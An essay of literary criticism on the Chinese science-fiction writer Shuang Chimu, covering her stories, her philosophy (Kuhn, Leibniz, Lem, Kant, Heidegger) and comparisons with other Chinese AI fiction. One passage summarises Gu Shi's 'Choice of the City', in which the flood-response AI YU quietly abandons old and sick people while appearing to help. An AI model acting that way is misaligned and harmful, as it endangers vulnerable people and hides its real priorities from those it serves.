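# Shuang Chimu's short fiction on AI, consciousness and machine minds

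## What has Shuang Chimu written about artificial minds?

Shuang Chimu (双翅目, born 1987) is the pen name of Feng Yuan, a Chinese science-fiction writer with a doctorate in aesthetics from Renmin University of China in Beijing. Her first degree was in philosophy. The pen name is the Chinese term for Diptera, the insect order that includes flies and mosquitoes. The table of contents of *Chinese SF* (2021), a special issue of the British Science Fiction Association's journal *Vector*, gives both names and lists her among eight contributors to a roundtable.

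Shuang Chimu's early story 回音壁 ("Echo Wall") dates from 2015, and 2025 was her tenth year of writing under that name. She told the *Qingdao Daily* reporter Li Wei (李魏, 2025), in *当我们以科幻的“新奇”理解世界*, that she had published four collections in that time, from *The Rooster Prince* (公鸡王子) to *Mercury Retrograde* (水星逆行). Yilin Press published *Mercury Retrograde* in January 2025. It contains five novellas, which she wrote mainly in 2021 and 2022, several of them as an outlet when she was stuck on an academic paper. She regards the book as the end of a phase, before she turns to novels.

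An artificial mind is a made thing, such as a robot or a program, that a story presents as thinking, feeling or having a point of view. Machine consciousness is the possibility that a machine has experiences of its own, beyond behaving intelligently. A writer can portray an artificial mind without settling whether it is conscious. For example, a robot butler that plans dinner and argues about the wine is an artificial mind in the story, whether or not it experiences anything. "Posthuman" describes beings or societies changed so far by technology or evolution that "human" no longer clearly fits. The term doesn't require a machine, since the distant descendants of human settlers would qualify if they had grown gills.

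Of five stories from across her career, only "The Pot Ghost and the Suitcase Man" has a documented description as a story about AI, which comes from the editors who selected it. "My Family and Other Evolving Animals" is about animals evolving in space. Two novellas from *Mercury Retrograde* are about a man who lives his life again and a writing brush with a literary pedigree, and neither Li nor Shuang Chimu calls them AI stories. "The Rooster Prince" remains unclassified.

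### "The Pot Ghost and the Suitcase Man"

This story (盆儿鬼与提箱人) came out in Chinese in January 2020, in the volume 猞猁学派 ("The Lynx School"). Later that year it appeared in German, as "Der Wannengeist", in Hao, Chen and Wang's *Quantenträume* (2020), an anthology subtitled as stories from China about artificial intelligence. The copyright page dates the book to October, but Author Wars' bibliographic entry, *Quantenträume*, lists it as on sale from 14 September. At about forty pages, the story is one of the longer pieces in the anthology.

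Shi Zhanjun, one of the two editors, writes in the introduction that the stories, chosen through an intensive selection, look at present-day life from the angle of AI. That is decent evidence that AI matters to "The Pot Ghost", but it does little to show how. An editor could pick a story for such a book because its main character is a machine, because its characters use one, or because a ghost makes a good metaphor for a program. Shi does not discuss individual plots, and the pot ghost's abilities and limits, the suitcase man's treatment of it and the story's ending remain unchecked.

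The title, 盆儿鬼 ("pot ghost"), is also the short title of an anonymous play from the Yuan dynasty (1271–1368). In the play, a potter who keeps an inn murders a traveller for his money, burns the body in the kiln and works the ashes into a pot. The ghost then badgers an old man into carrying the pot to Judge Bao, the incorruptible magistrate of Chinese legend, who punishes the crime. Shuang Chimu's later novellas rework well-known classics, so the shared title seems more likely to be deliberate than a coincidence, but it is unconfirmed whether she reworks the play's plot or only borrows its name.

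If she did borrow from the play, her story doesn't fit easily into Shi's own account of Chinese literature, which separates the old tales of ghosts and monsters from science fiction. Shi says the old tales satisfied longings that real life left unfulfilled and warned people that their misdeeds would be punished, but had no basis in science and no deeper thought about humanity's future. In Shi's account, Chinese science fiction began about a century ago, out of a new esteem for modern science. A tale of a murdered man who gets justice from inside a pot belongs with the old ghost stories, yet Shi's anthology presents a story about a pot ghost as science fiction.

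The German title drops the suitcase man but keeps the ghost, and *Geist* means "mind" as well as "ghost". A mind shut up in a vessel could easily stand for a program in a machine, but this interpretation is based only on a translated title.

### "The Rooster Prince"

The title story of her first collection, *The Rooster Prince*, may be an early story about a robot or AI, but its plot has not been checked, including whether the prince is a machine. Li's interview mentions the book only as the first in her ten years of collections. The story is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that she began with artificial minds. The same is true of "Echo Wall" and 超生游击队 (2020), roughly "The Over-Quota Birth Guerrillas".

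### "My Family and Other Evolving Animals"

Readers have described *My Family and Other Evolving Animals* (我的家人和其他进化中的动物们) more fully than any of her other stories. Carmen Yiling Yan's English translation opens *New Voices in Chinese Science Fiction* (2022), a collection of eight authors whom the editors presented as new to English. The Author Wars bibliographic record dates the original to 2019 but names no magazine. The story may have first appeared in *Science Fiction World*, China's best-known science fiction magazine. It is also uncertain where her other stories first appeared.

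The story is set in 2119, when nearly a hundred giant stations are already in space and a new one will leave in four years to carry out ecological experiments in deep space. Yev, a reviewer on the Goodreads page for *New Voices in Chinese Science Fiction*, calls the story almost entirely speculation about how ecosystems might change in space, centred on fruit flies, with the science conveyed through one family, especially its youngest daughter. The blogger Ryan (2023), in *New Voices, New Perspectives*, writes that the events begin when "Mom" accidentally lets fruit flies loose in a space station, setting off a chain of rapid evolution.

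Fruit flies suit a plot in which a child watches evolution happen at home. In warm conditions, the common laboratory species goes from egg to adult in about ten days, which allows about thirty-five generations a year. The four years before the new station departs are enough for about 140 generations, which would take humans 3,500 years at twenty-five years per generation. A sealed habitat speeds evolution further. Because only a few flies escaped, any rare traits they carry can become common quickly, and they may meet none of the predators that would limit their numbers on Earth. Once their numbers or habits change, every species that eats them, competes with them or relies on the same food also faces new pressure.

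None of the reviewers mentions an AI, a robot or a thinking program. The flies can multiply, adapt and upset an ecosystem, but no reviewer describes them as having thoughts or a point of view. People built the station, and someone let the insects out by mistake, but the flies adapted through mutation and selection, without a designer. This is close to the opposite of an artificial mind, which someone deliberately builds to think.

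The posthuman label is harder to judge. The reviewers describe a recognisable household, with a mother, a daughter who has her own ambition, and what Ryan calls the dynamics of a family taking part in a new diaspora. None of them reports that these people have stopped being human in body or outlook. The title, however, gives the label slight support. It plays on *My Family and Other Animals*, Gerald Durrell's 1956 memoir of a childhood among the wildlife of Corfu, and the word "other", which is also in the Chinese title, counts the family among the evolving animals, though the flies evolve faster. On that reading, the story is about the conditions under which people might one day become posthuman, and its characters are near the start of the process.

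None of the reviewers gives away the ending. Rogan, on Goodreads, highly recommends the story but thought its one crisis was resolved too quickly and seemed almost out of place. Ryan found that the story dragged a little but was thoughtful and layered. Yev called it a pleasing slice of life. The three broadly agree that the story's interest lies in a changing habitat and the family living through the change.

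### Two novellas from *Mercury Retrograde*

Minds are more central to 太阳系片场：宇宙尽头的茶馆 ("Solar System Film Set: The Teahouse at the End of the Universe"). The story is based on Lao She's 1957 play *Teahouse*, which follows a Beijing teahouse and its manager, Wang Lifa, from the last years of the Qing dynasty to the late 1940s. Wang bends to every new regime to keep the business open, but he loses it and hangs himself. Shuang Chimu keeps Lao She's language, character logic and narrative frame, but moves the story to a quantum film set at the edge of the universe. Li describes an ending in which the manager is reborn through one iteration after another.

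A restarted manager is an artificial mind by the definition above if a machine generates him, even if he talks like a man from old Beijing, but he is a repeated human mind if the film set somehow brings back a living person. He would also need to remember his earlier runs to try to live differently; otherwise he would come to the same ruin each time. Li doesn't make clear how the set works or whether the manager remembers. Li praises the novella's scenes of "emergence" (涌现), a word that scientists use for complex behaviour arising from simple parts and that AI researchers use for abilities that appear as models grow. That one word from an interviewer is not enough to classify the novella as an AI story, so "altered mind" is the safer description. A companion piece in the same "Solar System Film Set" series starts from Chekhov's play *The Seagull*.

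The title novella, "Mercury Retrograde", might also involve a nonhuman mind. Li asked whether it drew on the unsolved riddle in *Solaris*, Stanisław Lem's novel about a planet whose ocean may be a single intelligence. Shuang Chimu warmly praised Lem's book but did not say whether her novella drew on it.

The brush appears in 毛颖兔与柏木大学的图书资料室, roughly "The Mao Ying Rabbit and the Reference Library of Cypress University". The brush comes from "The Biography of Mao Ying", a mock-official life by the Tang-dynasty writer Han Yu (768–824). Han Yu presents a rabbit-hair writing brush as a court servant called Mao Ying, who records everything for the First Emperor, goes bald in his service and loses his position. In the novella's last line, a male character watches the brush move quietly upstream into what Shuang Chimu calls the "ancient future" of the underground stacks.

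A strict reading of the definition of an artificial mind could include this brush, since a brush is a made thing. Han Yu's brush has a career, a master and a grievance. If the brush in the novella also thinks or feels, it is an artificial mind without a computer, and its literary ancestry is some eleven centuries older than the robot's. Li calls the brush the key to the whole text, but Li's account doesn't make clear whether the brush has its own point of view or only drifts upstream while a man looks on.

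## Which philosophical ideas does she bring to her fiction?

Shuang Chimu told Li in a July 2025 interview that her love of science fiction was a large part of what drew her to philosophy. She calls the intersection of the two a "hidden foundation" of her stories. She explained much of that foundation in the interview and added to it a year later in an academic article under her own name.

### Philosophy as world-building

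In science fiction, world-building means constructing the rules, history and ideas of a fictional world. Shuang Chimu sometimes thinks of philosophy as world-building in closer contact with reality, and she considers this the deepest similarity between the two fields. She sees it this way because, as a student, she kept having to learn new "paradigms" in modern European philosophy, Chinese thought and the history of religion, and each time it felt close to learning the world of a science fiction novel.

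She takes the comparison from Thomas Kuhn, the American historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists normally work inside a shared framework, from which they learn what to ask and what a good answer looks like. As results that don't fit the framework accumulate, they lose confidence in it and eventually adopt a rival. Even familiar words can then change meaning. Ptolemy's followers, for example, counted the Sun and Moon as planets but not the Earth, whereas Copernicus's followers counted the Earth but not the Sun.

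This works well as a description of reading. Someone new to Ptolemy has to work out from the text what a planet is, much as someone new to a novel has to work out what counts as a person in it. It fits less well with Kuhn's account of why frameworks change, because scientists give up a framework under pressure from results it can't explain, while a novelist can keep a world that would fail every experiment. Shuang Chimu partly addresses this problem by requiring that philosophy stay close to reality, though she doesn't explain what keeps it there. She also offers 知识型 as an alternative to "paradigm". This is the usual Chinese translation of the French philosopher Michel Foucault's "episteme", meaning the unspoken assumptions that determine what can count as knowledge in a given period. It may suit her better because it covers much more than the natural sciences.

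She sometimes borrows a philosophical framework to plan a story's structure or theme, but she prefers questions that traditional philosophers never reached, or never approached in a particular way. She thinks a novel can try to express things that a paper cannot argue. For example, a novelist can follow her reborn teahouse manager from one life to the next without settling whether he is the same person, a question that a philosopher writing about him would have to answer and then defend. Such a story gives readers no argument to check, but Shuang Chimu claims only that fiction can try to express such things.

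### Baroque and classical thought

Shuang Chimu uses "baroque" to describe a complex, nested and relational way of thinking and writing, which she contrasts with a stable and linear "classical" way. The word usually refers to the ornate European art and music of roughly 1600 to 1750. She credits the contrast to scholars she doesn't name, and explains it using Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and Isaac Newton, who invented calculus at almost the same time.

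Newton thought space and time were absolute, meaning that they would exist even if they contained nothing. Leibniz thought they were relational. He held that space is the order in which things exist alongside one another, and time is the order in which events follow one another. If everything in the universe moved three metres to the east, Newton would say that everything was now in a different place, although nobody could detect it. Leibniz would say that nothing had changed, because the distances between things would be the same. Newton had a good argument for absolute space. Water in a spinning bucket climbs the walls even once it turns at the same speed as the bucket, so its motion relative to the bucket can't be the cause. Newton concluded that the water was rotating relative to space itself.

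Shuang Chimu points out that the calculus people use today looks more like Leibniz's than Newton's, and she says Leibniz's version rests on the same relational idea. The notation gives her some support. Leibniz's *dy/dx* compares a tiny change in one quantity with a tiny change in another. If *y* = *x*², then *dy/dx* = 2*x*, so near *x* = 3, *y* changes six times as fast as *x*. Newton described how fast each quantity changes over time, which gives *ẏ* = 2*xẋ*. Dividing *ẏ* by *ẋ* gives the same 2*x*. Because the two methods agree, a believer in absolute space can use Leibniz's notation without contradiction. His calculus therefore resembles his theory of space but does not prove it.

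She builds a story out of relations between layers, whereas a "classical" writer would set one line of events against a fixed background. Critics called her *Teahouse* novella a "folded narrative", and she agreed. By her account, she folded Lao She's text into a science fiction setting, his reflections on his own era into her generation's experience of social change, and the strangeness of science fiction language into his old Beijing speech. A reader has to keep Lao She's China, present-day China and the film set in mind at once.

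Shuang Chimu has noticed that readers who love literature, or know Lao She well, tend to rate the novella very highly, while others feel kept at a distance. Li told her that most readers' first impression of *Mercury Retrograde* was of an academic paper without footnotes. She accepts this resistance as part of the experiment. In her view, the natural sciences have already become baroque in how they describe the world, while publishers and readers push fiction towards simple, functional prose.

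Shuang Chimu finds the baroque in Shakespeare's repetitions, exaggerations and paradoxes. Her favourite Chinese translations of him are by Zhu Shenghao, who rendered some of the verse passages in the style of the *Songs of Chu* (楚辞), an ancient collection of southern Chinese poetry full of repetition, long elaboration and dense comparison. She takes how well this style suits Shakespeare as a sign that Chinese has had its own baroque, which writers could revive.

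### Lem and the limits of explanation

Shuang Chimu read Lem's *Solaris* (1961) as an undergraduate and finds it hard to imagine a better book on its themes. In the novel, generations of scientists fill libraries with theories about the planet's ocean without establishing what it is or what, if anything, it wants. When Li asked whether she was an agnostic or a mystic, Shuang Chimu said she was a "partial agnostic" and not a mystic.

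She means that the world can be explained, but never completely. People can observe many of its mechanisms, sort them and draw general conclusions. But with some ultimate questions, they may only be able to admit that the question exists. She does not claim, as a mystic might, to reach the answers by some means other than observation and reasoning.

Her example is Lem's *His Master's Voice* (1968), in which scientists on a secret American project try to decode what looks like a message from space. They use part of it to make a strange substance but never find out what the message means. Towards the end, several scholars offer grand theories of the universe. Shuang Chimu is interested in how these theories contradict one another yet agree in places, without any of them being mystical. She concludes that the universe allows many explanations but that a final understanding stays out of reach.

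Lem's novel illustrates her position better than it supports it. When theories compete, the question may be unanswerable, or the evidence may just not have been found yet. Nineteenth-century physicists had competing explanations of why the Sun shines, including falling meteors and slow contraction, and later physicists found that the cause is nuclear fusion. Lem's puzzle stays unsolved because he puts the senders, if there are any, beyond the scientists' reach. A partial agnostic needs some way to tell questions that can never be answered from those that haven't been answered yet, and Shuang Chimu doesn't give Li one.

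### Reworking the classics

Lem also influences how she treats the Chinese past. She told Li that her attitude to it is "not entirely positive", and she agrees with Lem that ideas from ancient or mystical traditions can be beautiful but of little use against present problems. She returns to older material to find ways of thinking that fit modern or postmodern ones, and rejects both restoring the past and being nostalgic for it. That aim sets her apart, at least in principle, from the "Chinese-style science fiction" that Huang (2024) criticises in *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other* for presenting tradition as an exotic novelty. She doesn't say which way of thinking she found in Han Yu's mock biography of a writing brush.

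When Shuang Chimu was writing most of *Mercury Retrograde*, she could find no way to deal with the crises of the present in fiction, and she admits that looking back was partly an escape. She thinks her next phase will have to face those crises. She traces the theory of Chinese science fiction to the May Fourth Movement, the campaign around 1919 for "Mr Democracy" and "Mr Science", and wants writers in the genre to avoid or take apart feudal class attitudes, conspiracy thinking and prejudice about sex and race.

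She chose the plays *Teahouse* and Chekhov's *The Seagull* because she sees both as belonging to a turning point into modern society, when people's minds and institutions come under strain together. By moving them to the end of the universe, she hopes to show that such crises aren't confined to one nation or period. She also rebuilt the scripts as prose in reaction to the many novels that now read like scripts. Li suggested that a classic might need science fiction to reach people today, but Shuang Chimu disagreed. She thinks the classics can manage without it, though she worries that readers are losing the habit of reading deeply and doubts that literature will return to its former heights.

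Shuang Chimu wrote her Lao She and Han Yu pieces partly to find out whether the language of Chinese science fiction could work together with literary Chinese. Chinese science fiction writers take most of their technical vocabulary from translations of Western terms, and to her the result often sounds like "translationese" (翻译腔), cut off from the rest of the language. Literary Chinese has thousands of years of rhetoric and form behind it, and the two sound awkward in the same sentence. Lao She's first act is set in 1898, two years before Max Planck introduced the quantum into physics, so nobody in the teahouse could have known the word 量子 ("quantum"), yet in her version they live on a quantum film set. She believes that science fiction can bring neglected parts of the language back into use.

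### Imagination, Kant and Heidegger

Her academic work contains a similar argument against nostalgia. *Beyond poetic nostalgia*, which she wrote alone and published in the technology-assessment journal *TATuP* on 6 July 2026, defends imagination as a way of judging technology. The paper's biographical note places her at Nankai University in Tianjin and omits her pen name, but it mentions her 2021 Renmin doctorate and her science fiction, so she is clearly the same Feng Yuan.

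Technology assessment is the study of what a technology is likely to do to society. Researchers in its "hermeneutic", or interpretive, branch examine the stories people tell about future technologies to learn what they value and fear. Feng argues that these researchers should include science fiction in their sources because it shapes how a society imagines a technology.

She argues against the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976). In his early reading of Immanuel Kant, Heidegger took imagination to be the common root of sensation and thought, an idea Feng admires. She thinks he lost it later, when he looked to poetry, above all in German and ancient Greek, for a defence against technology. She doubts that poetry so remote from technical reasoning can examine technology. Even if it could, she thinks, a return to the roots of Western poetry would do little for societies with a colonial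 past and a pressing need to develop.

She prefers Kant's own account, especially his idea of "reflective judgement". In most judgements a person applies a rule they already have, as when someone counts three sides and calls the shape a triangle. In reflective judgement the person starts with the case and has to look for a concept to fit it. New technologies often call for this kind of judgement because they arrive before anyone has rules for them. Kant says that imagination and understanding play freely together when people find something beautiful. In the experience of the sublime, people meet something too vast for imagination to picture, and reason supplies the idea of the whole. Feng proposes that fiction can give readers both experiences through a technology that doesn't exist yet.

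She acknowledges that Kant was writing about taste, and the extension to technology is her own. It leaves a gap, because Kant insisted that a pure judgement of beauty does not depend on what a thing is for, while anyone assessing a technology has to consider its purpose.

The article contains little about AI. Its main discussion concerns "Twin Sparrows", a story by Chen Qiufan in *AI 2041* (2021), his book with the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee. In the story, twin orphans each have an AI companion. Feng stresses that these are not "autonomous intelligences". Adults supervise and adjust them, and each reflects its child's temperament. She credits Chen with anticipating the use of large language models in education. She doesn't discuss whether the companions experience anything, and she doesn't mention Lem, although one companion is named Solaris.

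A funding note lists a Chinese Ministry of Education grant for her research on creation and art in Gilles Deleuze's philosophy. Deleuze wrote *The Fold: Leibniz and the Baroque* (1988), so he is probably the source of her habit of linking Leibniz, the baroque and folding, though she didn't mention him to Li.

### Phenomenology and philosophy of mind

People commonly describe her fiction as drawing on phenomenology and philosophy of mind. Phenomenology is the study of experience from the first-person point of view. Philosophy of mind is the study of what minds are and how they relate to bodies, behaviour and matter. In Li's interview, she doesn't name either field or discuss machine consciousness.

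There is some indirect evidence that Feng draws on phenomenology. She knows the work of Heidegger, one of its central figures, well enough to separate his early insight from his later nostalgia. But she writes about his views on technology and poetry, mostly to reject them, and doesn't try to describe lived experience as a phenomenologist would.

The most promising lead on philosophy of mind is in a Vector roundtable based on a panel at the 2019 World Science Fiction Convention in Dublin. There, Shuang Chimu called her department "the department of cognitive philosophy" and described its growing interest in how people understand technology. She thought that new theories about the perception of science and technology could help explain how Chinese readers make sense of science fiction. She was discussing human perception, not machine perception. Her other remarks were about aesthetics and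 academic life. She had at first left Chinese science fiction out of her thesis because she feared that the examiners couldn't assess it properly, but two years later she thought she could add at least two chapters. She also recalled an audience's curiosity about an old *Science Fiction World* cover, and how few examples she could offer of art that combined technology with Chinese culture.

A critic may still find either field in the stories. The teahouse manager's repeated lives raise an old question about personal identity, whether or not Shuang Chimu intended it, but this interpretation is not evidence of what she was reading. Leibniz would have given her a direct way into the subject. In the *Monadology* (1714), he imagines a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill and argues that a visitor walking inside would find only parts pushing against one another and nothing to explain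 a perception. When Shuang Chimu brings up Leibniz with Li, she talks about calculus, space and time, not the mill.

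## How do her stories compare with other Chinese fiction about AI?

"The Pot Ghost and the Suitcase Man" is one of fifteen stories in *Quantenträume*, the 2020 German anthology by Hao and colleagues. Jing Bartz and Shi Zhanjun edited the book with *Renmin Wenxue* (*People's Literature*), a leading Chinese literary magazine that has published science fiction since 1978. In the introduction, Shi calls the stories varied and sympathetic, and argues that science fiction needs a "hard core" of science and a "soft core" of literature that leads back to life. In English, the titles include "The Housemaid", "The Reverse Turing Test", "Cloud Love", "Murder Case LW31" and "Mission: Saving Humanity", which suggest a wide range of stories, though titles are weak evidence about plots.

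*Artificial Gods*, a Chinese anthology from the same year, has fourteen stories by twelve writers. According to Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future*, its AIs range from powerful destroyers to innocent creatures. Several Chinese writers also disagreed about AI itself at a November 2020 seminar described in the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*. The novelist Baoshu saw no limit to what AI might become, but doubted that present methods, which imitate human thinking, would get it there. Fei Dao, who writes fiction and teaches literature, feared that humans and AI might have values too different for mutual trust. Chen Qiufan saw AI as a mirror that shows people what they miss from a human-centred point of view. Because Chinese writers don't share a single outlook on AI, it is more useful to compare Shuang Chimu with particular writers.

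### Machine experience and human effects

Fei Dao's *The Storytelling Robot* (2025) is about a king who wants a new story every night and a robot that learns to invent them. When the king demands the most marvellous story in the world, the robot stops just before the end because two endings score the same on its mathematical model of storytelling. The king dies without hearing either, and the scientists wipe the robot's memory and put the robot in a museum. The Chinese original dates from 2013, and the story is also in *Quantenträume*.

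An ordinary program choosing the highest-scoring ending would break a tie easily, for example by taking the first one on its list. The robot can't, because the king once ordered it to tell only the most marvellous tales, and it takes this to mean a single best one. When the king tells it to use either ending, the two orders conflict and it shuts down. Years later it tells him that it can suffer, and that a current of regret runs through its circuits whenever it thinks of giving up one of the endings.

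Fei Dao openly raises the question of machine consciousness and leaves it unanswered. The scientists admit that they no longer understand the robot, so they can't rule out that its regret is real. But its job is to invent moving things to say to the king, and its expression of regret could be one of them. If the regret is real, the scientists who wipe the robot's memory at the end may be harming someone as well as losing a story.

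Xia Jia is more interested in what people get from talking to machines. Her *Goodnight, Melancholy* (2017) alternates between two stories. In one, the mathematician Alan Turing confides in Christopher, a conversation program he has written. In the other, a depressed woman looks after a robot rabbit called Lindy, which eventually repeats her confidences back to her.

Xia explains that Christopher follows six rules, such as repeating the last few words as a question, or answering anything sad with an apology and the claim to be sad too. When Turing first says that he loves Christopher, it only thanks him. He tells it the right reply, and it answers that it doesn't understand. In a later conversation it gives that reply. Xia asks whether a machine has passed Turing's test or a lonely man has been talking to himself. Her list of rules makes the second much more likely, yet the conversations comfort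 him whether or not Christopher has feelings. Lindy's help doesn't depend on feelings either, and by the end the therapist says that the woman no longer needs her.

In "Chinese Encyclopedia", which opens *Quantenträume*, Xia writes about machines that talk to each other. A laboratory packs a hundred toy seals for shipping and mislabels the container. The seals have AI that can learn a human language from nothing, and when staff finally open the container, the toys are chattering in what seems to be a language of their own. A linguist argues that the only way to understand them is to go in and talk to them.

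Xia sets this beside a disease that leaves each patient speaking a language nobody else understands. Her narrator turns to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that a language only one person could understand is impossible. Someone who privately names a feeling "love" has nobody to check their usage, so they can't tell whether they are using the word correctly or only think they are. The hundred seals avoid this problem because they can correct one another. But a language would show only that they can communicate, which they might do without feeling anything.

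Mu Ming's "By Those Hands" appears in the same English anthology as Shuang Chimu's fruit-fly story. According to a review on SciFi Mind, the story is about Old Tang, a master weaver who splits bamboo into strands as thin as hair, and a neuroscience student who trains a mechanical hand to match his work, as a first step towards reproducing all the human senses with AI. Old Tang believes his work is flawless because he has a stillness of soul that younger people have lost. If the hand weaves as well without it, either the stillness was never necessary or there is more than one way to weave perfectly. The reviewer says the conflict is mostly about how people adapt, and finds the ending a bit facile given the depth of the questions Mu Ming raises.

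Gu Shi, an urban planner, wrote "Choice of the City" (2023) about an AI called YU that runs the emergency response to catastrophic floods. According to The World of Chinese's *Seven Chinese Sci-Fi Writers You Should Be Reading in 2026* (2026), a city planner in the story notices that YU prioritises speed when it guides her child but slows down when she is alone. She realises that it is abandoning old and sick people. Yang (2026) notes in *New wave of Chinese sci-fi takes shape* that the ending is open. Gu told an audience in Beijing that the choice is between facing climate change together and giving power to those more likely to survive.

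Neither summary gives YU's exact rule, but a simple one would have this effect. A rule of saving as many future years of life as possible would always give the only place in a boat to a child with seventy years left rather than a pensioner with ten. People could object to that rule whether or not YU feels anything.

Shuang Chimu is hard to place among these four because her only documented AI story is "The Pot Ghost", whose plot has not been checked. Her *Teahouse* novella is more about personal identity than machine feelings. Fei Dao, who appears in the same anthology, is interested in machine consciousness, but that doesn't show that she is too.

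At the 2020 seminar, the critic Feng Zhang, who writes as Sanfeng, described two trends in recent Chinese AI fiction. The first follows the shift in AI research from programs that ran on hand-written rules to neural networks that learn from examples. Zhang said that writers had noticed this change, and that Xia Jia, Mu Ming, Chen Qiufan and Hao Jingfang had all tried to trace where a robot's soul or consciousness might come from. Xia has written about both kinds of machine, since Christopher follows rules and the seals learn. The second trend is towards stories about the near future and the emotional and ethical conflicts that AI is already causing, often influenced by the television series *Black Mirror*. Gu's flood story, published three years after the seminar, fits this trend well.

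The Berggruen Institute's account of the talk doesn't mention Shuang Chimu, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so the omission is weak evidence that Zhang thought her unimportant. Zhang also has a chapter with the same title as the talk, "Algorithm of the Soul", in a book whose contents the bookseller Abbey's lists. But Shuang's known work fits the second trend poorly, since a teahouse on a quantum film set at the edge of the universe is far from next year's technology.

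### Chinese tradition as setting, form and argument

In "Choice of the City", Gu names the AI after Yu, the legendary hero who tamed China's great flood by digging channels to the sea. Yu was so devoted to the work that he passed his own door three times without going in. Gu's AI leaves people behind, and a reader who knows the legend will judge the AI against the hero. In "By Those Hands", the traditional craft of bamboo weaving provides both the setting and one side of the argument.

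Fei Dao mainly borrows a form. His king could belong to almost any country's fairy tales, and Lem had already written about a king with storytelling machines in *The Cyberiad*. But the robot's unfinished story seems to have a Chinese source. In it, an army with pikes made of the sharpest material in existence charges a city wall made of the most durable. This closely resembles a puzzle in the *Han Feizi*, a philosophical work from the third century BC, in which a merchant sells both a spear that can pierce anything and a shield that nothing can pierce. The Chinese word for "contradiction", 矛盾, literally means "spear-shield". If Fei Dao had the puzzle in mind, the robot is telling a story about the word for contradiction when contradictory orders make it break down.

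In "Goodnight, Melancholy" Xia relies mostly on Turing, Bernard Shaw and other Western sources. The Chinese details are everyday ones, such as a bowl of noodle soup and a theme park beside the Yellow River. This fits her comments at the seminar, where she denied that there is any essential "Chineseness" and attributed the differences from Western fiction to China's own experience of modernisation. Chen also said that adding Chinese symbols or expressions to a story for their own sake is laboured and superficial.

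Shuang Chimu uses tradition more thoroughly than any of these four stories do. Gu borrows a name and Fei Dao probably borrows a puzzle, but Shuang Chimu's *Teahouse* novella takes on the language and structure of Lao She's whole play, partly to test how well science fiction mixes with literary Chinese. Gu's YU could be named after Noah instead and most of the story would remain, though the comparison with the hero would change, whereas Shuang Chimu's novella would not work without the play.

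### Plain and difficult prose

Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, also wrote the preface to *Quantenträume*. He says that science fiction is popular literature and will develop only if it stays that way, and that what a writer says matters more than how. Although he also asks for a variety of styles, the preface is a poor fit for Shuang Chimu's later work, in which the language is a large part of the experiment.

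Fei Dao comes closest to Liu's ideal. His sentences are short, and every story the robot finishes begins and ends with the same phrases. When the robot breaks off, the whole palace knows from the missing last phrase that something has gone wrong. Gu's dilemma is also easy to state, although a summary conveys little of her style. Mu Ming asks more of her readers by switching from a third-person account of the weaver to the student's first-person narrative.

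Xia is the best writer to compare with Shuang Chimu because her story is difficult in a different way. Her sentences are mostly simple, but readers have to connect two stories that share no characters, one of which reads like an essay. In a postscript, she says that she sent friends the Turing sections without telling them they were fiction, and many believed them. Xia's story is probably easier to follow. She explains the Turing test before relying on it, while Shuang Chimu expects readers to know Lao She already. Xia also turns one of Turing's mathematical proofs into a story about a machine judge, and she includes five footnotes, which readers wanted in the paper-like *Mercury Retrograde*.

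That difficulty may be limited to one period of her work. The complaints are about her later novellas, and English-language reviewers described the earlier fruit-fly story as a family story rather than a puzzle.

### How distinctive is she?

Work by Mingwei Song, a scholar of Chinese literature at Wellesley College, supports the view that Shuang Chimu is typical of her generation. Song's *New Wonders of a Nonbinary Universe* groups her with eight other women and nonbinary writers, including Gu Shi and Mu Ming, all born between 1983 and 1992. Song says this generation imagines time without beginning or end, creatures that combine self and other, and kinship across species. Song also proposes reading Chinese science fiction as a break with "dualist thinking", the habit of sorting the world into opposed pairs such as male and female or human and nonhuman. This is broader than the usual meaning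 of dualism in philosophy of mind, that mind and matter are different kinds of thing.

The description suits a story about a family that counts itself among the evolving animals. But the summary of Song's talk doesn't discuss any of Shuang's stories, and the category is very wide. Song reads *The Three-Body Problem* in the same way, although Liu is decades older and has a reputation for "masculine" science fiction. By March 2026, Song was describing a whole "second wave" of younger writers as nonbinary, in a video for an event that Yang reported. Gu was the only one of the seven writers featured there who was on the earlier list. Ma, Chan and colleagues (2021) had already asked in *Roundtable* whether Chinese science fiction in general could help people move beyond binary thinking.

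The trait may not be especially Chinese. Huang argues that the line between human and nonhuman also breaks down in Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Jeff VanderMeer. For AI, Huang pairs Asimov, whose robots become more human, with Hao Jingfang, whose AIs have no emotions and pursue their own goals. Huang's paired readings do not include Shuang Chimu, so the thesis offers no interpretation of her stories to compare with Song's.

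Her own criticism is better evidence that other writers share her aims. Writing as Feng, she praises Mu Ming's "The Serpentine Band", a time-travel story about jade carving, painting and garden-building. She contrasts the crowded space of Western baroque art with the story's soft curves and deliberate emptiness, and says the story ends by combining "Chinese beauty and Baroque science". She insists that Mu Ming returns to the past to think about technology, not out of nostalgia. Shuang Chimu says almost exactly the same about her own fiction. She also notes that most Chinese science fiction writers today have either scientific training or a doctoral-level education, so her academic background is less unusual than it looks.

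I think Shuang is still distinctive, but in a narrower way. None of the four stories compared here rebuilds a famous literary work while keeping its language, and none depends as heavily on the reader's knowledge of one. This conclusion is tentative because much of the evidence about her comes from her own interview, and writers explaining their work tend to stress what sets it apart. A close reading of Mu Ming's "The Serpentine Band" beside Shuang's novellas might show that Mu Ming is attempting something just as demanding.
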